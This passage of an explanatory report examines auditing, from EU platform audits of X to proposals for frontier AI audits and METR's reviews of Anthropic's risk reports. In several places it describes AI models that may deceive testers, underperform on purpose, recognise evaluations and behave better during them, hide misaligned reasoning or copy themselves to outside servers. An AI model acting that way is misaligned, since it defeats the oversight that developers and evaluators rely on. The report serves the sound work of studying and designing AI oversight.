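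FTI went further than the Commission on systemic risk and was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on it. X limits the reach of borderline posts instead of deleting them, and treated this policy only as a safeguard. FTI pointed out that leaving such posts up could also create risk, and that X should have assessed both effects. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but could not produce it.

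The FTI report also has flaws. Its table of conclusions lists the duty to confirm receipt of a user's notice twice, once with a negative conclusion and once with a positive one. FTI also declined to annex the documents that prove its expertise, saying that they might circulate without limit. Critics prefer the report to the Big Four's work mainly because FTI was willing to reach conclusions that its client disliked.

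X refused to adopt FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was still uncertain and that the Commission might reach a different view. It then replaced FTI with BDO. Only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the rounds. The DSA permits such changes, and other EU audit regimes require companies to rotate auditors to protect independence. But FTI was the only auditor to have criticised X's risk management in this way, and BDO, as a member of the European Contact Group, could be expected to follow the group's guidance.

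BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) on X covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO reached no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating, and no negative conclusion on any individual duty. It still issued a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, although the regulation provides for one only when there is at least one negative conclusion. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion, also because of the number of investigations. The Commission fined X three months after BDO's report.

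Audit conclusions can be compared with the Commission's findings for few platforms besides X. KPMG counted 15 Commission investigations by the end of 2025, of which five had led to preliminary findings and three had concluded, one with X's fine and two with binding commitments. In most cases where a comparison would be useful, the auditors had withheld their conclusions. For TikTok, for example, KPMG gave no view on the advertising repository or researchers' access. In the second round, no auditor gave any platform a negative conclusion on the article about data access, but the Commission fined X under that article within days of the reports' publication.

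### What the regulator adds

When Facebook commissioned its civil rights audit in 2018, it could choose the scope and ignore the recommendations without explanation. The DSA sets the scope of its audits and requires platforms to explain publicly why they reject a recommendation. It also requires the company to attach its contract with the auditor to the report, which is how Holznagel could see that EY and Meta had agreed to leave legal interpretation aside. Readers of a voluntary audit would rarely have learned of such an agreement.

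The Commission can also open its own investigation and demand more information. KPMG counted 58 such demands. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, a page advertising its audit services. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that X's fine was lower than expected and did not take into account the revenue of Elon Musk's other businesses. The fine was still more than 200 times the most a New York employer would pay for a year without a bias audit.

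The public record does not show that the audits contributed to the fine. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, three months before FTI started work, and announced its preliminary findings before FTI had finished. Its regulation describes audits as one of several sources of information for regulators, so the Commission never promised that they would lead enforcement. Audits may help less visibly, for instance by giving officials a list of weak points to ask about, but outsiders cannot see whether they do.

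Hartmann and colleagues warn that platforms could use their market power against the auditors they hire, and want journalists and campaign groups to have access to platform data as well. This would give the public a source on each company besides its auditor. By obstructing researchers, X also kept out people who could have checked its auditor's work.

Holznagel wants auditors to interpret the law, test more and consult outsiders, and suggests that the Commission could treat an inadequate audit as a breach of Article 37 by the platform. Albert doubts that even an audit like FTI's would be enough, because FTI's audit also relied heavily on documents and internal controls.

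The Commission has meanwhile required an independent external audit of X's compliance with a Commission decision. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, called X's plan for researchers' access to data "overall inadequate to address the infringement". The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying its main requirements, according to Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. X has six months to carry out the plan under closer supervision.

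## Conditions proposed to keep AI safety audits meaningful

European law specifies what auditors of platforms must check and lets a regulator act on the results. Frontier developers, by contrast, have mostly decided for themselves whether to let outside assessors in, whom to invite and what to show them. Supporters of auditing these companies know how audits have failed elsewhere, and many of their proposals set conditions meant to prevent the same failures.

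### Why public information is not enough

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders will learn less and less from reading a developer's safety reports and testing the products it sells. A developer may use its riskiest systems only inside the company, or sell versions with fewer guardrails to selected customers. It also has good reason to withhold details that would help criminals get round its safeguards. Systems that combine several models are hard to understand from their final answers, and a more capable model might deceive its testers or underperform on purpose.

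Without independent inspection, the public has only the developer's word that its models are safe. The developer's safety teams can come under pressure to test less or approve a model sooner so that it ships on time. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, now head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said of the standard practice that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

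Supporters can also point to British and American government institutes, which have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Financial auditors regularly examine company secrets without publishing them. Waiting for a disaster before acting puts lives at risk. The United States began requiring approval of new medicines before sale only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a medicine killed more than 100 people.

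This is a strong argument for giving someone independent access to the companies, but not necessarily a private firm, since a state inspector with the same access could check the same claims. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because they think governments struggle to hire specialists and keep pace with the technology, and because they do not want a single institution to hold all the power over AI. They accept that private auditing without public oversight could become "compliance theater". Some of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and would gain work if audits became normal.

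The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, also supports outside assessment of safety claims, but only "where appropriate", and in a voluntary system the developer decides when it is appropriate.

### An audit of the whole company

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require the auditor to have deep and secure access to non-public information. Verification means confirming that a claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring something, such as how well a model finds weaknesses in software.

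One proposed condition is that auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can still mislead. An auditor may test the main product while a customer uses a version with weaker safeguards. The company may loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool a week after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm inside a larger program that lets it take many steps with outside tools. Securing the public service doesn't stop a thief from copying the model from a poorly guarded server. Proponents of this condition call these mistakes abstraction errors, because the auditor or the reader treats a part as the whole.

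### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers don't overinterpret its result. At higher levels, audits last longer, and auditors get more access and accept fewer claims without checking them. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
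|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months, with outside access to several versions of a model and some internal information | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with deeper access to the systems, internal safety documents, logs and staff across the company | Problems in areas it did not sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
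| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing", a paper published in January 2026, recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It suggests that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible in 2027 if companies, governments and philanthropists soon invest heavily in the necessary tools.

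The third column is the most useful part of the scheme. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 conclusion, auditors report that they found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A reader who knows what AAL-1 leaves out will understand that more skilled testers might have got the model to do more.

The EU's platform audits suggest that stating a level of assurance will not be enough. X's first auditor used a looser definition of "reasonable assurance" than the European Commission's, and Facebook's auditor could be highly confident about a 72-hour limit that the company had chosen itself. The AI scale partly addresses this because it also describes how much of the company the auditor examined.

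Readers could still mistake the level for a grade. It describes the auditor's work, so an auditor could in principle conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible, but "AAL-3 audited" would look good in an advertisement. The word "audit" may also lead people to expect too much. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some other professions' standards. Financial auditors have defined their terms for decades, and many people still wrongly believe that a clean audit rules out fraud.

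### Five conditions for evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, publicly supported embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. American regulators already station inspectors at nuclear power plants and the largest banks, although those inspectors answer to the government.

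More than 100 researchers and practitioners responded on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an association that evaluation organisations set up in December 2025. Its signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set five minimum conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them or makes their pay depend on what they find.
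- **Several evaluators.** Each company brings in more than one organisation, with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact material only for a limited time and only for certain purposes, such as protecting trade secrets, privacy or public safety.
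- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators can publish unflattering conclusions without facing a retaliatory lawsuit or losing their funding.
- **Access like that of privileged staff.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff in private.

The signatories name the forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of existing terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, an assessment that meets AEF-1 discloses who the evaluators were, what they examined, what limits the company placed on their access, what they could not publish, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. They say the standard also requires that payment not depend on the result and that evaluators be free to choose their own methods and measures of success, so that they do more than confirm the company's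 tests.

Much of AEF-1 therefore concerns disclosure, which tells readers that an evaluator depends on its client but does not remove that dependence. The letter links to three early adopters, METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all founding members of the forum. A harder test is whether developers will accept the terms from evaluators they might prefer not to hire.

### How the safeguards compare with the evidence

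Other writers have proposed further safeguards, including accreditation for auditors and a permanent board to write their standards. Precedents in other industries are relevant to most of these ideas, but much more to some than to others.

| Safeguard | Failure it should prevent | Evidence from other audits |
|---|---|---|
| Company does not choose or pay the auditor | Auditor shades the report to keep the client | Gujarat supports it, in combination with repeat checks |
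| Several evaluators | Nobody notices one evaluator's mistake or bias | Gujarat and New York support repeat checks; in the EU, auditors followed shared guidance |
| Deep access | Auditor sees only what the company chooses to show | Factories and New York support it; in the EU, auditors had access and still left out algorithms |
| Publication with few redactions | Company claims more than the auditor found | The Bangladesh Accord supports it; in New York, some employers withheld reports |
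| Protection from retaliation | Auditor softens its findings out of fear | X's change of auditor is suggestive; no evidence on lawsuits |
| Stated level of assurance | Readers over-read the result | The EU gives reason for doubt |
| Testing specific claims | Auditor gives a vague verdict that nobody can check | New York and the EU show that a precise claim can still be too narrow |
| Conclusions that expire | Readers rely on an outdated result | The Karachi fire supports it |
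| Accreditation | Unqualified people carry out audits | Factory records link training to fuller reports; certificates did not prevent false readings in Gujarat |
| Standards board | Criteria go out of date or vary between auditors | No direct test; a vague standard for DNA software shows that a board can get it wrong |

### Who pays the evaluator and who can dismiss it

The forum's ban on pay that depends on findings would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where an auditor could have agreed to a fixed fee in advance and still skewed its readings to win the next year's contract. The experiment's reforms weakened that motive by taking the choice of auditor away from the plant.

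Brundage and colleagues recognise the weakness of having AI companies pay their own auditors. They suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund, an industry levy or the companies' business customers might pay instead, but they recommend none of these yet and call for progress by the end of 2026. Their scheme requires someone else to pay only from AAL-3 upwards, so companies could still pay their auditors at the two lower levels, which the paper expects them to use first.

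They would also limit how much of an auditor's revenue may come from a single client. The usual ceiling elsewhere is 10 or 15 per cent, which they think may be too strict for a market with so few clients. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the companies they audit. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, already bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on its evaluation.

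Funding rules do not address an evaluator's dependence on access. Even an evaluator funded by donations needs the developer's permission to return. In a voluntary system, a developer that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement, and the forum's fourth condition asks developers to promise not to do so. X's case shows why this promise matters. The company dropped the only auditor that had criticised its handling of systemic risks, though nobody has established that the criticism was the reason.

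The signatories also fear lawsuits, about which the precedents contain little evidence. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors are usually much poorer than developers, so a cautious auditor might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. They propose legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow good practice, but not so much that nobody is liable when an audited system does harm.

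### Second opinions

A second evaluator is most useful if it looks for something the previous one didn't. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from facial recognition. The American government's standards institute regularly tested such software, but for years it did not measure differences between demographic groups. After an outside audit, Gender Shades, drew attention to the problem, the institute began measuring these differences and found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

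Some second opinions achieve much less. In Karachi, Abdulrauf Shaikh found the locked exit that the certifiers had missed while visiting for another client, but he told only that client, so the workers never learned of it. In the EU, several large auditing firms belonged to the same industry group, which advised them to withhold conclusions on matters under investigation. The letter addresses the Karachi problem by letting evaluators publish their disagreements. The EU problem could easily recur in AI, where the evaluators belong to one forum and follow a standard that it wrote.

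There are also too few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, and they put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have independent external evaluations, but makes allowance for those that can't find qualified assessors. If every developer brought in several organisations to cover a range of risks, as the forum wants, the same people would have to examine competing companies, and each company would worry about keeping its secrets.

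### Access, and the will to use it

Factory auditors usually saw the areas that managers chose to show them, and auditors in New York struggled to get data from software vendors. The forum's fifth condition would remove these obstacles by giving evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Brundage and colleagues add a rule from financial auditing that auditors should draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

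Even with the same access as senior staff, an evaluator would learn no more than those employees could. If a few executives hid a training run from their own safety team, the evaluator would not learn of it either. Auditors would try to rule out such deception only at AAL-3 and above, for example by accounting for all the computing power the company uses.

Auditors must also be willing to use the access they have. EY had Meta's full cooperation and still gave no opinion on some of Facebook's duties. A frontier evaluator with on-site access could similarly leave the most contentious questions out of its contract. The forum's third condition would at least expose such omissions, because evaluators would have to publish their terms of work.

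### Problems that the company fixes before publication

Supporters of auditing disagree about what an auditor should publish when it finds a problem and the company then fixes it. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and companies to work together, with companies having a chance to fix problems before the report comes out. They compare this to security testing, in which testers look for weaknesses and help to fix them.

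In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that an audit can lose its purpose when a company submits an unsafe system expecting the auditor to help repair it. They say the company has already failed to build a safe system, and the auditor should report that failure even if the fault has been fixed. In their view, an audit that nobody can fail is not a full audit. They would also see it as a warning sign if a company's own records showed no safety failures before the auditor arrived.

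The two positions are compatible if the report lists the faults that the company repaired. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record the company's objections and explain how the auditors dealt with them. But they would also let a company publish a summary if the auditor confirms it is fair, and a fair summary might omit repaired faults. Readers then could not tell whether the company had repaired one fault or forty. The Bangladesh Accord published each factory's faults alongside its repair plan, and Accord factories still made most of the repairs. This suggests that companies can tolerate such disclosure, though Accord factories risked losing their buyers if they refused.

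Manheim and colleagues also describe how auditing can make development more dangerous. When auditors work inside the development process, under the company's control or under confidentiality agreements, the company can use each failed test to adjust the model until it passes. Audits then aid development when they should restrain it. The model may keep the underlying ability, and users may bring it back with clever instructions or further training. In the worst case, repeated testing against simple audits could teach a capable model to deceive its testers. Embedded evaluators would be especially exposed to this risk because they work so closely with the developers. Manheim and colleagues still accept embedding because evaluators need to talk to the engineers, but they insist that the confidentiality agreements be public.

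They describe a mechanism by which audits could increase risk, which the factory and platform cases lack. It remains a prediction, because they do not document a model that became more dangerous through an audit. Their most quoted phrase, "actively harmful", refers to the spread of inconsistent standards that nobody follows, not to audits as such.

### Specific claims with an expiry date

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, centre on publicly reported assessments of specific claims. A developer might claim, for example, that its monitoring would detect a model that copied itself to an outside server. An evaluator can plan an attack to test that claim and report the result, but cannot test a statement like "we take safety seriously". The approach also makes overstatement easier to spot, because anyone can compare the company's announcement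 with the claim the evaluator tested. HireVue would have found it harder to advertise the audit of one product as a verdict on its assessments in general.

This works only if companies make claims that are worth testing. Brundage and colleagues note that developers have often made vague claims about their safeguards, and that their safety frameworks often set the threshold for unacceptable risk very high. Even a precise claim can mislead, as New York's impact ratios do when data pooled across employers hide a disparity at one of them. So someone outside the company has to identify which claims are missing. Under the available schemes, auditors could do some of this by evaluating a company's practices against outside standards as well as its own statements, but those standards are still limited.

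An audit's conclusions can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion specify the model version and safeguards it depends on, and lapse when these change. RINA defended its Karachi certificate by saying that conditions had changed within two months. If so, the certificate gave little assurance by the time of the fire, although it was still formally valid. AI developers change their products much faster than factories change their buildings, and there is no agreement on how large a change should invalidate an earlier result.

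### Accreditation and standards boards

Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care, and identified five questions that designers must settle: how to choose the auditee and the scope, how to keep the auditor independent, what access and protection auditors get, what qualifications and methods they need, and what happens after the report. Nearly all the programmes had specific standards, and all gave auditors some access to confidential information, whereas outside auditors of AI often had neither.

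Accreditation belongs to the fourth feature. Gujarat's auditors were certified and had relevant degrees, yet many of their readings were false. A certificate shows that an auditor can do the work, but it does not give the auditor a reason to report honestly. Competence still matters, since factory auditors with more training reported more violations.

Brundage and colleagues therefore pair accreditation with an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board that Congress created after the Enron scandal. It would inspect audits, perhaps by having another auditor repeat them with the same access, and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. Precedent supports repeating earlier checks better than any other part of the proposal, since this exposed false readings in Gujarat and New York City's careless reviews. But the oversight body has to use its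 powers. Gujarat's regulator could strike off inaccurate auditors, yet its officials mostly treated the reports as a formality.

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board to keep audit standards up to date. They argue that a standard written for the first version of ChatGPT would soon have been useless, because in less than a year ChatGPT moved through several underlying models and gained the ability to handle images. They also cite AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran several copies of a language model to carry out long plans. OpenAI had not anticipated such use when it tested the earlier model. The board could revise its tests after surprises like this, with developers and people affected by AI taking part.

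KPMG's complaint that auditors lacked guidance on systemic risk supports creating a body that can interpret vague duties. But an American standards board wrote rules for DNA software that laboratories could satisfy without setting any limits on the software's use. An AI standard could be equally weak if developers sit on the board that writes it. Governments can supervise such bodies, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board shows, and proposals for governments to license AI auditors depend on the same kind of supervision.

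### What better auditors still could not measure

Even an honest auditor with unlimited access would lack reliable tests for some of the greatest dangers, including misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. An analysis on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes two ways to show that a test would catch a misaligned model. Testers can check whether the model can fool the test, or plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the test finds it. The author argues that neither kind of evidence yet strongly supports the tests now in use.

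In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that a model able to recognise a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. It argued that evaluators therefore need access to the model's internal workings, and that without it they may soon be unable to verify strong claims that humans will keep control of AI systems. An evaluator might then confirm that a developer ran every test in its safety framework and reported the results truthfully, but be unable to tell whether the model is safe.

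Shared methods are only beginning to appear. In July 2026 government institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, Japan and the EU, published the network's first guidance of this kind, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It covers only automated evaluations of models, not the staff interviews, governance and security that a company-wide audit would include. The UK government's AI Security Institute expects the guidance to make results easier to compare, but reports that members still have open questions about evaluating AI agents, which act with little supervision.

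Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until someone does this for frontier AI, readers can't tell how much an audit's conclusions depend on who conducted it.

### Who must act on a bad report

None of the proposals gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. The forum wants evaluators to be able to reach the board and the public. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Manheim and colleagues argue that an audit should establish the facts and leave regulators and the public to decide what to require, much as a financial auditor reports that a company is insolvent without shutting it down. This division of labour is sensible if someone acts on the findings. In Gujarat, pollution fell mainly at plants the regulator was likely to close,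 and in Bangladesh, the Accord obliged brands to stop doing business with factories that refused repairs.

The same writers insist that auditing complements regulation rather than replaces it. The forum adds that embedded evaluators should not replace broader access for independent researchers. These statements will not stop audits from replacing stronger measures, however, as happened under Britain's Modern Slavery Act when disclosure took the place of stricter duties. Brundage and colleagues warn against a bargain in which companies would gain a broad shield from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified people, which they think would leave almost everyone worse off.

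In the meantime they hope that customers, insurers and governments will prefer audited developers, and they want public bodies to demand audits before buying AI for health care or defence. That would put pressure on companies that depend on such sales, but much less on a developer like Safe Superintelligence, which they cite as a company that does not prioritise selling products.

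## METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic gives METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) more access than it gives any other outside evaluator. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. It has asked people not to call its early tests audits, and described them as research collaborations or informal pilots of what an audit might involve. During those tests, its staff worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what they found. Nobody formally expected their results to affect a release, and they thought their access was too limited for a proper evaluation.

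METR wanted to correct a belief that it officially oversaw the leading companies and would raise the alarm if it saw something dangerous. Its staff worried about accidentally safety-washing the companies. When people read too much into an audit, they usually misread the auditor's opinion, but here METR had published no opinion, and its involvement was enough to reassure people.

People disagreed about what prevented real audits. An Anthropic employee, answering critics online, said they knew of no outside party that could do one yet. A critic replied that Anthropic could give METR unreleased models, better access and permission to publish. To METR, the companies' willingness to share information seemed a bigger obstacle than its own capacity. METR's later reviews support that view, because their depth has depended heavily on what Anthropic agreed to show.

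### From checking compliance to reviewing risk

In an earlier version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, covering only procedural compliance. It also promised to seek outside experts' comments on its reports about dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

Even a narrow compliance check had some value while the policy contained a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, since a reviewer could have reported that Anthropic had broken it. Anthropic dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, wrote that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk, a criticism that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The firmest remaining commitments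 are to publish regular Risk Reports, to maintain a safety roadmap, and to get approval for major advances in capability from senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission.

In a Risk Report, Anthropic argues chapter by chapter that the danger from its models is low. Outside reviewers then judge the argument, which comes much closer to assessing substantive adequacy than the old yearly check would have. But Anthropic no longer promises to stop if the reviewers find its safeguards too weak. The Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's reviews of that report came from its own dealings with Anthropic.

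### The terms METR worked under

METR published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments between October 2025 and November 2026, and a longer assessment alongside the last one. The terms differed each time, so judging one review by another's terms would be a mistake.

| Published | Subject | What METR could see | Disclosed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by AI models | The unredacted report | METR could examine what Anthropic withheld from the public |
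| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other private evidence | METR judged the redactions against four criteria |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February Risk Report | The report and further private material | METR published its original review beside an updated one |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August Risk Report | The internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
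| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, in the August Risk Report, with a separate assessment | The private report, internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could say so, and say whether its findings depended on it |

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a further arrangement under which six METR employees work inside the company. None of the five reviews resulted from this arrangement.

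### The first three reviews

Anthropic wrote the pilot report as practice for duties that its policy might later impose. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that a misaligned model's own actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". They released it with two reviews, one by Anthropic researchers and one by METR, and both agreed that the risk was low. According to METR, the public version contained much of the evidence that Anthropic cited, including tests of what the models could do, trials with deliberately misaligned models, and a description of the safeguards. METR had also independently estimated how long a software task several Claude models could complete, so it could compare some of Anthropic's claims with its own measurements. This is the closest these reviews come to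 the repeat readings in Gujarat.

In March, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. It doubted whether Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests meant to detect misaligned behaviour, was sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected more. It recommended studying more closely whether models recognise tests and whether they can disguise misaligned reasoning.

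The May review criticised Anthropic more sharply. The company had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field, and cited a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the survey showed little about the overall risk because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it fully.

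METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. An auditor who reported only whether the risk was low would have endorsed Anthropic's conclusion without mentioning the bad survey.

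Anthropic shared its planned corrections, and METR expected the public report to change accordingly. METR also published its original review and recommended that people read that one. This let readers see faults that Anthropic was about to fix, which would have stayed hidden if METR had reported only on the corrected version. But the review came out about three months after Anthropic released the model, too late to influence the release.

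METR accepted Anthropic's overall verdict in all three reviews, which a sceptic could call lenient. The May review is the best evidence against this, because METR said that Anthropic's own case had not persuaded it and explained what had. Agreeing was also easier while the models were clearly not capable enough to pose the danger.

### A veto that Anthropic did not use

The October review covered the August report's chapter on misalignment. According to the chapter plan in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that its monitoring would probably limit the harm from known misalignment. Anthropic listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which was METR's main doubt in March. The chapter also included Claude's review of the assessment, although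 Claude was among the systems being assessed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they had read only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. After the company commented, the reviewers made minor changes, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

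Anthropic deserves credit for its restraint, but a veto can distort the public record even if the company never changes a word, because the public sees only the reviews the company was willing to release. Employers in New York had a similar effect when they commissioned bias audits and then declined to post them. METR reduced the problem by disclosing the veto, which alerts readers that there may be reviews they have not seen. METR's reviewers expected different terms to govern its future work.

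### Six evaluators with employee-like access

Anthropic described the new terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story reprinted by NDTV, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over publication because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had become more open as they went on. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews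 with staff and prompt publication, and be open about limits on access.

METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic may share details after internal approval if the stakes justify it. The six evaluators are also separated from the rest of METR, so colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their findings. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the colleagues best placed to notice a mistake from checking for one.

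Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The highest tier adds employee-like access, with similar rights to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic can block publication of its review. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

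Accenture, the consulting company, takes part through its AI business, Faculty, which evaluates Anthropic's models and tries to make them misbehave. Anthropic pays for this work directly, under the client-pays model, though it has said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government funds. *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (The Straits Times) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the partnership over five years. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the condition in the evaluators' open letter that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic announced the partnership on the day the letter came out.

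METR is funded by donations and says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Companies do give it access to models and usage credits, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's funding rules do not resolve that objection, since people can share friends and opinions without exchanging money. METR was also chosen by Anthropic rather than assigned by an outside body.

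Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it has admitted that the comparison is imperfect. The security consultant Jacob Krell pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that bank examiners come in larger numbers. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork and miss whatever they had no time to read. He still thought the deal was better than nothing. John Strand, who owns another security company, called it the best news he had seen all week.

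### The November reviews and the factor of two

METR's November work concerned one early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic would reach it when AI's help let the company make two years' worth of progress in AI capabilities in one year. The worry behind the threshold is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. Each round of faster progress would leave less time to check a new model before it helped build the next. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by that point Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

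Anthropic had updated the threshold in the same August report in which it judged whether it had reached that threshold. In the public version, it wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

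METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, and crossing it does not mean that a catastrophe is likely. METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported.

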